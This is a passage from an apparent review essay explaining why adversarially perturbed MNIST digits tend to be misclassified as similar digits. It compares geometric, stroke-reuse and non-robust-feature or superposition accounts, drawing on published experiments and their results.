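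Errors are concentrated on a few digits, so two classifiers that often choose the same wrong digits would often agree by chance. Their agreement would exceed the roughly 11% expected if they chose wrong digits evenly and independently. This may partly explain the less linear network's 54.3%. The gap between 54.3% and 84.6% is therefore better evidence for a shared linear component than the 84.6% alone.

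The result may be compatible with the tables from Catak and colleagues, whose two networks often differed in their most common wrong answer. Catak and colleagues attacked each network separately, while Goodfellow and colleagues showed both classifiers the same perturbed images. Two networks may give the same answer for an image already pushed strongly towards 9, even if different perturbations work best against each.

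Linearity thus partly predicts the target but doesn't explain why the target should look like the source. A linear classifier can also be biased toward certain digits regardless of the image. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a deep network, it gave some digit a probability above one half for almost every image. That digit was 5 in 45.3% of these cases and never 8. Noise has no source digit to resemble, so a similar bias could account for some of the cases where Zheng and colleagues' network misclassified other digits as 5.

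Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the linearity account. They agree that the effect of a perturbation grows with the number of pixels, but point out that the logits grow too, so the relative effect stays the same. When they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier were just as visible as before.

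They also disagree about what such perturbations look like. Goodfellow and colleagues saw nothing in theirs that related to 3s or 7s, while Tanay and Griffin saw something close to the average 3 minus the average 7. If Tanay and Griffin are right, fooling a linear classifier on this task means adding a faint version of the difference in shape between the two digits, much as in the seven-bar example.

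### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closest. The seven-bar classifier is an example. Between two classes, the boundary lies halfway between their averages and at right angles to the line joining them, so the shortest path across it follows the visible difference between the classes.

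A trained classifier's boundary can tilt away from that position. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a boundary can tilt along a direction of low variation without changing the labels of many ordinary images. In one calculation, Tanay and Griffin set the variance along the tilt to a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changed the labels of only 0.2% of the images. After such a tilt, the boundary lies close to the data, and a small step in a direction of low variation is enough to cross it.

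One experiment tested the idea on MNIST 3s and 7s with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary to leave a wide margin between two classes. It varied regularisation, which discourages the classifier from fitting every training image exactly. With strong regularisation, the classifier's weight vector was about 4 degrees from that of the nearest-centroid classifier. With weak regularisation, the angle was about 83 degrees, and the perturbations were smaller and looked like random noise.

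Two classes allow only one wrong answer, so these experiments can't show which of the nine wrong digits a ten-digit classifier would report. The idea gives no clear prediction for ten digits, because the result depends on how much the boundaries tilt. Similar digits would still lie across the nearest boundaries if the tilts were small, as in the nearest-centroid classifier, but large tilts would make the distances depend on directions that may have little to do with shape.

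Tilting could make confusion between similar digits more likely. Tanay, in *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, attributes tilting to overfitting, in which a linear classifier uses directions in which the images vary little to separate training images it could not otherwise separate. Since 4s and 9s overlap more than 0s and 1s, the boundary between 4 and 9 might tilt the most and pass closest to the images. This is a guess that goes beyond the two-class evidence. Tanay also cautions that the simple picture of a tilted plane does not apply to deep networks, whose boundaries are far more convoluted.

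### Dimpled manifolds

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) address deep networks directly. They start from the observation that realistic images fill only a thin sheet, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. They approximate the MNIST sheet with 16 dimensions, while the full image space has 784.

"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" proposes that training first pulls the decision boundary close to the whole sheet of real images, then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training image lies on the correct side. The nearest part of the boundary is then just above or below the sheet. A perturbation crosses it by leaving the sheet almost at right angles, without moving towards real images of another digit.

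Distances on MNIST support this. Shamir and colleagues found that an L2 version of PGD had to move images an average distance of 3.68 to change the classifier's answer when confined to the sheet, but only 1.05 when kept off it. In ordinary perturbations, the part along the sheet contributed 8% of the change in the gap between the source and target logits.

That small part was still recognisable. In a perturbation that turned an 8 into a 2, it darkened the strokes that would have to disappear to open the two loops. An attack confined to the sheet turned a 7 into a 9 by drawing a loop at the top. People also saw a 9, so this change doesn't count as an adversarial perturbation under the definition used here.

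Another MNIST measurement fits the model less well. A random perturbation would have about one seventh of its length along a 16-dimensional sheet, but the attacks had more than a quarter, so they were less perpendicular to the sheet than random perturbations would be. Shamir and colleagues suggest that this is because even a linear classifier does well on MNIST. Perturbed digits may therefore contain more real digit shape than the model implies, although the part of the perturbation along the sheet did little to change the logits.

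The model was designed for two classes. For more classes, Shamir and colleagues say only that the directions off the sheet are roughly perpendicular for different pairs of classes. This does not imply that the boundary between 4 and 9 should be closer than the one between 4 and 0. The recognisable strokes show that a perturbation towards 2 contains some of the shape of a 2, but they don't explain why the answer was 2. If most of the movement is at right angles to every real digit, the concentration of errors on similar digits becomes harder to explain, because there must be a further reason why some off-sheet boundaries are nearer than others.

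### What adversarial training should change

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions of low variation. Shamir and colleagues argue that it deepens the dimples, which makes the route off the sheet longer. Either effect should make successful perturbations move images more towards real images of other digits, so more of the remaining errors should fall on similar digits. Tian and colleagues found frequent swaps between 6 and 8 on house numbers, which fits this expectation.

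Measurements by Paiton and colleagues on CIFAR-10 suggest the opposite. Adversarial training did flatten the boundaries, but it also made the mix of nearby wrong categories more even for eight of the ten source categories, all but birds and ships. They conclude that the categories near an image became less closely related to it in meaning.

The two findings are compatible if adversarial training affects near and distant boundaries differently. Paiton and colleagues counted the categories found in up to 50 directions, including some that a limited attack would never reach. The nearest boundary could still lead to a similar category while more distant ones lead to a wider mix.

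## Second explanation: the network reuses strokes and shapes

The geometric explanation treats a digit as a list of pixel values, while the second explanation considers what the network computes from them. Early layers respond to small edges and later layers combine them, so some numbers in the final representation may stand for high-level features, which are larger parts of a digit such as a closed loop at the top or a stem on the right. If a classifier recognises digits by their parts, the smallest perturbation that causes a wrong answer keeps the parts that the source and target digits share and changes the few that differ.

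The stem and horizontal bar of an open-topped 4 raise the logits for both 4 and 9, so an attacker aiming for 9 only needs to raise the feature for a closed top. An attacker aiming for 0 would also have to suppress the features for the stem and the bar. The arithmetic is the same as for the seven-bar display, with learned features in place of bars. But raising a feature may take a less visible change than half-lighting a bar, because a faint grey across the gap might be enough.

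The explanation assumes that all features are about equally easy to alter. But the limit on the perturbation applies to pixels, so a feature that responds strongly to small changes in ink is easy to alter, whatever shape it represents. The features must also include the position of each part. A 6 and a 9 have the same parts in different places, yet the network tested by Zheng and colleagues classified only 0.7% of its misclassified 6s as 9s, and none of its misclassified 9s as 6s.

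### Which pixels a classifier relies on

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) looked for small sets of pixels, which they call sufficient input subsets, that are enough on their own to produce a classifier's answer. Their MNIST network had two convolutional layers and classified 99.1% of test images correctly.

For an image of a 9, the procedure replaces one pixel at a time with that pixel's average value across the dataset, always choosing the pixel whose replacement lowers the probability of 9 the least. Once it has replaced every pixel, it restores them in reverse order, so the most important ones return first, and stops when the probability of 9 reaches 70%. The restored pixels form the first subset. The procedure then removes that subset and repeats the search on the rest of the image until the remaining pixels no longer produce a 9.

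Many of the subsets were pieces of strokes. Those for the digit 4 fell into eight groups. One group consisted of parallel slanted lines, a pattern that Carter and colleagues say never occurs in other digits. They then repeated the analysis on a network without convolutions that was about as accurate. The convolutional network relied mostly on short, connected strokes covering a small part of the digit, while the other network relied on pixels spread across the whole digit. A subset that was enough for one network was usually not enough for the other.

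Whether a classifier uses strokes depends on its design. A convolutional network might confuse two digits that share one short stroke even if their overall shapes differ, while the confusions of a network without convolutions should depend more on overall shape. Comparing the two networks' confusion tables under the same attack would test this.

Carter and colleagues also examined a 9 that an attack had altered, with as small an L2 change as it could find, so that the network confidently classified it as a 4. Looking at the altered image did not reveal how the attack had worked, but the pixel subsets that now produced a 4 resembled those from ordinary 4s. This resemblance suggests that the attack exploited patterns the network normally uses to recognise a 4, rather than scattered pixels unlike anything in a real 4.

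This is a single image, though, and the attacker chose the target. A 9 also already contains most of the strokes of a 4, so it is hard to tell which strokes the attack reused and which it added. An attack that makes the network classify a 0 as a 4 would be a better test, because a 0 has neither a stem nor a bar.

### Turning each layer's activity into a digit

Sufficient subsets show which pixels matter but not how the network's layers represent them. Zheng and colleagues tried to visualize those representations with InterpretGAN, a method that turns a layer's activity into a picture of a digit. They trained a separate generator network to make the pictures for each of the classifier's seven layers.

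1. The classifier processes an image, and a compression network condenses the output of the chosen layer into a shorter list of numbers.
2. The generator turns this list into an image of 32 by 32 pixels.
3. Another network, the discriminator, estimates whether the image is a real MNIST digit or a generated one. Training rewards the generator for images that the discriminator takes to be real.
4. The classifier reads the generated image. Training also rewards the generator if the classifier gives the same answer as it gave for the original.

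The generator's training reduces the loss

loss = log( 1 − D(x̂) ) − log p( f(x) | x̂ )

where x is the original image, x̂ the generated one, D(x̂) the discriminator's probability that x̂ is real, f(x) the classifier's answer for the original, and p( f(x) | x̂ ) the probability the classifier gives that same answer when it reads x̂. The first term falls as the image becomes more realistic. The second falls as the image retains more of what the classifier needs. Nothing in the loss rewards a faithful copy, so the generator can leave out details that the classifier does not use.

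For ordinary images, the generated pictures showed the right digit in slightly different handwriting. For images perturbed with untargeted PGD, the pictures drifted towards the wrong digit from layer to layer. A 0 misclassified as a 6 became a 6 that kept most of the 0's outline, and a 7 misclassified as a 3 became a 3 that looked like a bent 7. Zheng and colleagues concluded that although a perturbation changes only pixel values, it alters the network's information about where the strokes are.

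They then fed the generated pictures back into the classifier and counted how many it still read as the source digit:

| Layer | Standard classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (convolution) | 52.6% | 95.1% |
| 2 (convolution) | 26.3% | 94.0% |
| 3 (convolution) | 21.6% | 93.9% |
| 4 (convolution) | 9.9% | 92.6% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 90.1% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 90.0% |
| 7 (logits) | 3.5% | 89.5% |

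The pictures from the adversarially trained classifier changed little mainly because the attack usually failed. An adversarially trained network of this design classified 89.3% of images correctly under the same attack, which is almost the same as the share in the last row.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the steepest drops to the second and fourth layers, which discard information by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. Under attack, the position of that value changed in 40.9% of cases in the second layer and 18.1% in the fourth. When they averaged each block instead and repeated the adversarial training, accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack rose from 82.0% to 87.5%. These results help explain why the network makes errors, but not why it misclassifies a 4 as a 9 more often than as a 0.

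### Whether the pictures are evidence of strokes

The generator is trained to draw realistic digits whatever features the classifier uses, so its pictures can seem to show strokes bending into new digits even if the classifier doesn't use strokes. For example, a classifier could recognise digits by a pattern of scattered pixels that means nothing to people. An attack on a 0 would alter that pattern until the classifier outputs 6. The generator must then produce a realistic digit that the classifier labels 6, so it draws a 6, even though the classifier has no feature for a loop or a tail. If the layer's activity still contains the position and slant of the 0, the 6 may also follow the 0's outline.

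A generator can add a lot that isn't in the original image. In another of the paper's examples, Zheng and colleagues applied InterpretGAN to a network that classifies photographs of faces by gender. In one photograph, a microphone hid part of a man's face. The generator left out the microphone and filled in the hidden part of the face, which it could only have based on other faces.

The first layer's drop to 52.6% is also hard to interpret, because some of it may come from the measuring method. That layer's compression network has three convolutional layers of its own, and its training helps preserve the classifier's answer. Perturbations made for one network often fool another trained on the same data, so the perturbation may also have caused errors in the compression network. In any case, the first layer's filters cover only small patches of the image and can't detect a whole loop.

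One possible control is to shuffle the pixels of every training image in the same fixed order and train a classifier on the shuffled images. Neighbouring pixels would no longer belong to the same stroke, so the convolutional filters could not detect strokes. The generator would still draw normal digits, but the experimenter would shuffle them in the same way before passing them to the classifier. If 0s still turned gradually into 6s, that change would not be evidence that the original classifier used strokes.

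### Shapes that appear without a generator

An attack on a blank image avoids this problem because it uses no generator and has no source strokes to reuse. Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on a blank image, adding ink until the network classified it as a chosen digit. They could clearly recognise the target when it was 0, 2, 3 or 5. Those shapes must reflect what the network had learned, since the starting image contained none.

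The other digits were not clearly recognisable, including 4 and 9, which networks confuse especially often. The network could therefore classify an image as a 4 or a 9 without a readable version of either. The short strokes that Carter and colleagues found suggest that it may have learned only fragments of those digits.

Papernot and colleagues also ran this version of JSMA on real digits. Because it could only add ink, it could close a gap but not erase a stroke. The hardest targets to reach were 1 and 7, which have few strokes, and the easiest were 0, 8 and 9. This fits the stroke explanation, but a classifier that only compared pixels might show a similar pattern, since a 1 or a 7 usually contains less ink.

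Recognisable shapes can also emerge from perturbations that look like noise, as Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) report in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. For each ImageNet photograph, they made ten noisy copies, calculated a perturbation for every copy on each of 270 networks, and averaged the 2,700 results. The average often showed the outline of the photographed object.

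Researchers tested whether a network could identify the source object from the perturbation alone, choosing from 20 categories. The network had not been used to make the perturbations. With BIM, it was right for 56.0% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those from a single network, about the rate expected from guessing. People identified the averaged ones more accurately than the network did.

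Untargeted perturbations mostly contained a negative of the source object, which lowered the contrast of its features, while targeted ones more often added features of the target. Menn and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST as well as on photographs. If untargeted attacks on digits work mainly by weakening the source, then weakening the strokes that distinguish a 4 from a 9 could be enough, without adding any part of a 9, because the remaining strokes would favour 9.

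Averaging, however, keeps what the 270 networks have in common and cancels what is specific to each. The noise-like part that it removes may be what fools a particular network. The averaged perturbations were much better at fooling other networks. At the same size, they lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations made on one network lowered it only to 63.3%. The shared shapes may therefore do more to explain why an attack made on one network also works on others than to explain the errors in any one network's confusion table.

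### Perturbations that resemble the target

With adversarially trained classifiers, the shapes are visible without averaging. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018) used PGD to maximize the loss on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The images produced by attacking standard classifiers looked like noisy versions of the source image. When the classifiers were adversarially trained, the resulting images had clear features of another class, and people could often mistake them for members of that class.

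Most of the budgets were much larger than those used in training. For MNIST, the L2 budget was 4, compared with 1.5 in training, so some of the changes may be too large to count as adversarial perturbations. But the L-infinity budget was 0.3, the same as in training. The standard classifiers also had the same budgets as the adversarially trained ones, so the large budgets can't explain the difference between them.

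The effect also appears without adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues cite earlier work by Ross and Doshi-Velez, who trained networks for digits and other characters with a penalty on large gradients and found that targeted perturbations resembled the target. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found the same with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers, in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019). They call this effect "perceptually-aligned gradients", meaning that following the network's gradient towards a category adds features people recognise as belonging to it.

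The strongest demonstration comes from photographs. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used targeted PGD on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier to turn random starting images into recognisable objects. The classifier was only 45% accurate. They also added a particular feature to a chosen part of an image by raising a single number in the network's internal representation. This is close to what the stroke explanation requires, and a similar test on an MNIST network could show whether single numbers represent loops or stems.

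The features an attack adds don't always belong to the object itself. When Santurkar and colleagues trained one type of classifier to tell horses from zebras, the attack changed the backgrounds instead of the animals. Similarly, when Tian and colleagues placed digits on coloured backgrounds, the confusions depended more on colour than on shape.

This explanation is meant to account for the confusion tables of standard classifiers, but the perturbations that fool those classifiers mostly look like noise. Perturbations resemble the target digit most clearly in adversarially trained classifiers, which make far fewer errors under attack. Standard classifiers may use the same shapes along with many other patterns that hide them, but we can't confirm this by studying adversarially trained classifiers, because their training may have changed which features they use.

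### Why robust training has this effect

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) shows that training a linear two-class classifier against L2 perturbations turns its gradient towards the line joining the averages of the two classes. A nearest-centroid classifier's gradient also points along this line, so for digits the gradient follows the visible difference between source and target.

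Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, extend the argument to deep networks. They start from the same thin sheet of realistic images as Shamir and colleagues. Let f be the network's output for one class and u a small amount of random noise, equally strong in every direction with variance σ². The output changes by about ∇f · u, where ∇f is the gradient, and the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². If the noise is confined to directions off the sheet, only the off-sheet part of the gradient counts, so

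(squared change from off-sheet noise) / (squared change from all noise) = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

If a network barely responds to off-sheet noise, its gradient must therefore lie almost entirely along the sheet. Following the gradient then moves the image from one realistic digit towards another instead of adding noise.

Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but the network still has to separate real digits from one another, so it must respond to movement along the sheet. No ordinary training images lie off the sheet, so the network can become less sensitive to movement away from it with little effect on how well it separates digits. Srinivas and colleagues confirmed this pattern in networks trained with PGD, random noise and a penalty on large gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on this explanation to justify measuring perceptual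 similarity with adversarially trained networks.

Neither argument requires the network to have features for strokes. A linear classifier has no later layers to represent a loop, yet robust training can still give it a gradient shaped like the difference between two digits. The geometric explanation would therefore also predict the visible resemblance. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) says that adversarially trained networks pick up features based on shape, which it contrasts with texture, but it illustrates this with gradients from an ImageNet network. MNIST digits have very little texture for a standard network to rely on.

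Even robust networks can be highly confident about images with no recognisable shape. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested 18 networks. For each one, they adjusted random noise until the network gave a chosen CIFAR-10 category a probability above 90%. In almost all cases, the result still looked like noise. The process produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer with a network that classified 71% of images correctly under attack, but nothing recognisable with one that classified 43% correctly.

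Santurkar and colleagues started from random images that matched the average colours and layout of the chosen category, while Salvatore and colleagues started from noise that contained no such information. This may explain part of the difference between their results. An attack on a real digit starts with even more information about the target, since a 4 already contains much of a 9. A perturbed 4 that looks like a 9 is therefore weaker evidence that the network has learned the shape of a 9 than a 9 produced from noise would be.

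## Third explanation: patterns and overlaps that people do not see

Most perturbations that fool standard classifiers look like noise, yet the wrong answers are still mainly a few digits, many of which resemble the source digit. Two accounts are consistent with this, because neither requires the perturbation to look like the target digit. The first is that training images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. The second is that a network stores many features in too few dimensions, so an attacker can raise one feature by slightly raising many unrelated ones. Researchers developed both accounts mainly on photographs and artificial data, so applying them to digits takes some extra reasoning.

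### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

People tell a 4 from a 9 by its strokes, but training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps predict the label. If the stems of the 9s in a training set happened to be slightly darker than those of the 4s, a network could use that difference, and an attacker could reverse it with a change that people would overlook.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features and define them for a classifier with two classes. A feature f is any rule that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Let y be +1 for a 9 and −1 for a 4. The definition uses two averages over all images x:

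usefulness = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) that any allowed perturbation δ can produce

A useful feature has a clearly positive first average, and it is robust if its second average is also positive. A useful but non-robust feature has a negative second average. It points to the right label on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong one. A closed top would probably be a robust feature for telling 9s from 4s. A brightness difference of 0.02 spread over many pixels would not be robust, because an L-infinity budget of 0.3 lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 15 times that amount.

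The main experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own to train a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each photograph from CIFAR-10 until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target category, then changed its label to that category. For example, a photograph of a cat that the network now classified as a dog was labeled a dog, although people would still see a cat. They then trained a new network on these relabeled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

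They chose the new labels in two ways. With random targets, the visible object is almost no help in predicting the new label. With fixed targets, each category gets its own wrong label, so all the cats might be labeled as dogs and all the dogs as horses. A network that learned from the visible objects would then label ordinary cats as dogs. They repeated both versions on a subset of ImageNet.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
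|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is more striking because the visible objects were consistently paired with the wrong labels during training. The network could reach 43.7% only by learning patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real images of the target category.

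In a companion experiment, the researchers removed the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically. The adjusted image then contained mainly the features that this robust network used. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these images had good accuracy under attack, which suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data.

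### Objections to the experiment

Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network without using any pattern from the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. These perturbations did not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on the perturbed images did not learn to classify ordinary images. Non-robust features are therefore only one source of errors, and a confusion table does not show which source produced an error.

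Goh raised a different problem. A perturbation towards "dog" may add a little of what dogs visibly look like, so a network could learn from these traces of robust features. Goh measured this leakage for random targets and found that it accounted for only a small amount of accuracy. Leakage is an even weaker explanation for the fixed-target result, because the robust features of the source category would lead the network to wrong answers.

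Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the patterns carry much information. They trained networks on images containing only non-robust features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then measured how accurate a linear classifier was when it used what each network had learned, as a fraction of its accuracy when the network was trained on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the fraction for the worst of the four methods was 0.31 with non-robust features and 0.79 with robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that work for one kind of training. They also found that classifiers trained on supposedly robust images had limited resistance to a stronger attack.

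That objection matters less for digit errors than for the general theory. The networks in the confusion tables all learned from labelled images, where the shortcuts do work. If a shortcut helps a network recognise 9s, an attacker can use it to make the network read another digit as a 9, even if the shortcut is useless for other tasks.

### Which wrong digit non-robust features favour

The relabelling experiment does not explain why an untargeted attack would favour a similar class. When the targets were random, the attacker pushed each photograph towards a category regardless of resemblance, and a network trained on the resulting images still learned about those categories. An attacker can evidently use patterns for dissimilar classes too.

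*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) presents a mathematical model with the same gap. Each image is divided into patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, and many more contain a faint one. Together, the many faint features contribute more to training than the strong ones, and Li and Li prove that a two-layer convolutional network learns mainly from them. The largest allowed perturbation is about the size of a faint feature and far smaller than a strong one. An attacker can therefore replace the original class's faint features with another class's in many patches, while the strong features stay visible.

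All the features in this model are at right angles to one another, so no class is more similar to the source than any other. The model explains how a wrong answer can arise, but not why 4s become 9s in particular. Li and Li also report that their experiments on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 support their results on which of the two kinds of feature a network learns.

Non-robust features could explain why similar digits are confused if we also assume that strokes contribute little to the difference between those digits' logits. This may be true of a 4 and a 9, which share most of their strokes, and faint patterns would then account for a larger share of the difference. In the earlier invented example, the 4's logit was 3.0 above the 9's and 7.0 above the 7's. Suppose faint patterns provide 2.0 of each lead, and strokes provide the remaining 1.0 over the 9 and 5.0 over the 7. An attack that reverses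 the patterns but leaves the strokes alone changes each 2.0 to −2.0. The 9's logit is then 1.0 above the 4's, while the 7's is still 3.0 below it.

The perturbation in this example contains no part of a 9, yet the classifier labels the image a 9 because 4s and 9s look alike. This assumes that the faint patterns are about equally strong for every pair of digits. If the patterns separating 4s from 7s were much stronger and just as easy to reverse, the attack could produce a 7 instead. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which leaves less room for faint patterns than in colour photographs. Repeating the relabelling experiment on MNIST would show whether digits contain such patterns.

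### Features that share dimensions

In the second account, a network stores each feature of a digit, such as a closed top, as a direction in the digit's final representation. The further the representation extends in that direction, the stronger the feature. A layer with 32 numbers has room for only 32 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works as long as only a few features are active in any one image.

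Let v_j be the direction of feature j, with length 1, and a_j its true strength. The representation h is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its strength. When a later layer reads feature j, it gets

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over every other feature i

The second term is interference, the contribution of other features whose directions overlap with j's. On ordinary images it is small, because most of the strengths are zero. An attacker can make it large by raising many overlapping features at once. Suppose 40 features each overlap with the closed-top direction by 0.05, and a perturbation raises each of them by 0.5. The closed-top reading rises by 40 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.0, even though the top of the digit is no more closed than before.

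*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) uses overlap between features to explain why perturbations look like noise. The attacker raises many otherwise unrelated features because their directions overlap with the direction of the feature that matters. The paper explains the relabelling experiment the same way, suggesting that a perturbation towards "dog" contains a jumble of useful features from which another network can learn.

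The two accounts differ on what makes a feature easy to attack. In the non-robust features account, the weakness comes from the pattern in the image. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on how the network stores the feature. The same feature could then be hard to attack in one network and easy to attack in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the network's answer.

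### The best perturbation when features overlap

Stevinson and colleagues derive the best perturbation for a simple network with two linear layers. The first layer turns the input x into the representation h = W_e x, where W_e is a table of weights. The second computes each logit from a class vector, z_c = w_c · h. For source class s and target class t, adding a perturbation δ changes the target's lead by

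change in (z_t − z_s) = (w_t − w_s) · W_e δ = δ · W_eᵀ (w_t − w_s)

where W_eᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. As with the linear classifier earlier, the best perturbation of a fixed L2 size points the same way as the vector it multiplies:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_t − w_s)

Under the formula, each input i should change in proportion to v_i · (w_t − w_s), where v_i is the direction in which that input moves the representation. The perturbation therefore changes every input whose direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, including inputs that have nothing to do with either class.

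Their artificial task makes such side effects easy to see. Every input is a piece of evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer while the evidence still favours the original class. One successful attack on a network with seven classes and a two-dimensional representation slightly changed the evidence for several classes at once, by the amounts the formula specifies.

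They then compared the perturbations found by L2 PGD with those given by the formula, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations scored 0.00. A version of the network with a nonlinear output gave almost the same results, including 0.96 and 0.92 for the two larger sizes.

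Close agreement is expected in a linear network because, when one wrong class holds nearly all of the remaining probability, the gradient that PGD follows points almost exactly along W_eᵀ (w_t − w_s). The high cosine similarities confirm the derivation but don't show that overlap caused the vulnerability.

Removing the overlap provides better evidence. When the representation had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In a two-dimensional representation, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class vector to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

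### Why overlap could favour similar classes

The formula applies to any target, so something else must determine which target is easiest to reach. Consider an idealised image whose representation lies exactly along the source's class vector, h = a·w_s, in a network whose class vectors all have length 1. If q is the overlap between the source and target vectors (the cosine of the angle between them), the source leads by a(1 − q), and the difference between the two class vectors has length √(2 − 2q). Dividing the lead by this length, as for a linear classifier, gives the distance to a tie:

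a(1 − q) / √(2 − 2q) = a √((1 − q)/2)

With no overlap the distance is 0.71a, and with an overlap of 0.8 it is 0.32a. The class whose vector overlaps most with the source's is therefore the easiest to reach. Distances inside the network are only a rough guide to the pixel changes needed, but if the vectors for 4 and 9 overlap more than those for 4 and 0, there is a reason to expect a perturbed 4 to be misread as a 9. The perturbation doesn't need to contain a visible 9, because many small, unrelated changes can move the representation in the required direction.

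Which classes overlap depends on more than superposition. In the artificial task, it also depended on the training data. When evidence for two classes often appeared together, their vectors ended up at right angles, which reduces interference between them. In image classifiers, by contrast, Stevinson and colleagues found that classes with shared visual features, such as "cat" and "dog", had overlapping vectors. They suggest that the arrangement reflects which classes are hard for the network to tell apart.

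This makes the explanation partly circular. If the vectors for 4 and 9 overlap because the network already has trouble separating the two digits, the overlap does not explain where that trouble comes from. The overlap could still explain how their similar shapes lead the network to classify a 4 as a 9 after a perturbation that people see as noise.

### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on CIFAR-10 and other sets of photographs. They inserted a bottleneck just before the last layer that compressed the representation into a few dimensions. With ten categories, a two-dimensional bottleneck forces the class vectors to overlap strongly, while a ten-dimensional one leaves room for each vector to have its own direction.

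For each successful attack, they calculated the overlap of each class vector with w_t − w_s and estimated how much the pixel changes raised or lowered each class's logit. They then measured the correlation between these two sets of numbers across eight classes, leaving out the source and target because including them would have made the sets agree automatically. In one attack that changed the classifier's label from truck to car, the perturbation also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the logit for "horse", as expected from the overlaps.

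| Bottleneck dimensions (CIFAR-10) | Average overlap of class vectors | Correlation between the two lists | Similarity of overlaps across training runs | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

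The two-dimensional network's much lower accuracy does not explain the high correlation. A ResNet-50, a large convolutional network, classified 94.5% of ordinary images correctly with a two-dimensional bottleneck, and its correlation was still 0.80. Part of the increase may be arithmetical, since both lists depend on the same class vectors and can differ in fewer ways with only two dimensions.

The correlation describes what happens to the eight categories that are neither source nor target. It does not measure whether an untargeted attack ends in the category with the greatest overlap, which is what matters for a confusion table.

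The similarity across training runs is more relevant. Networks that started from different random weights developed nearly the same pattern of overlaps, which suggests that the pattern comes from the images. If digit classifiers behave the same way, two networks of the same design should favour the same wrong digits. The two MNIST networks that Catak and colleagues tested often favoured different wrong digits, but they differed in design as well as starting weights.

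Shared overlaps would also explain why perturbations made for one network fool another. In the artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the training data constrained the arrangement of the class vectors. Attacks transferred in 5% of cases when the data left the arrangement free, 33% when the data partly fixed it and 98% when the data almost fully fixed it.

### Does superposition cause the vulnerability

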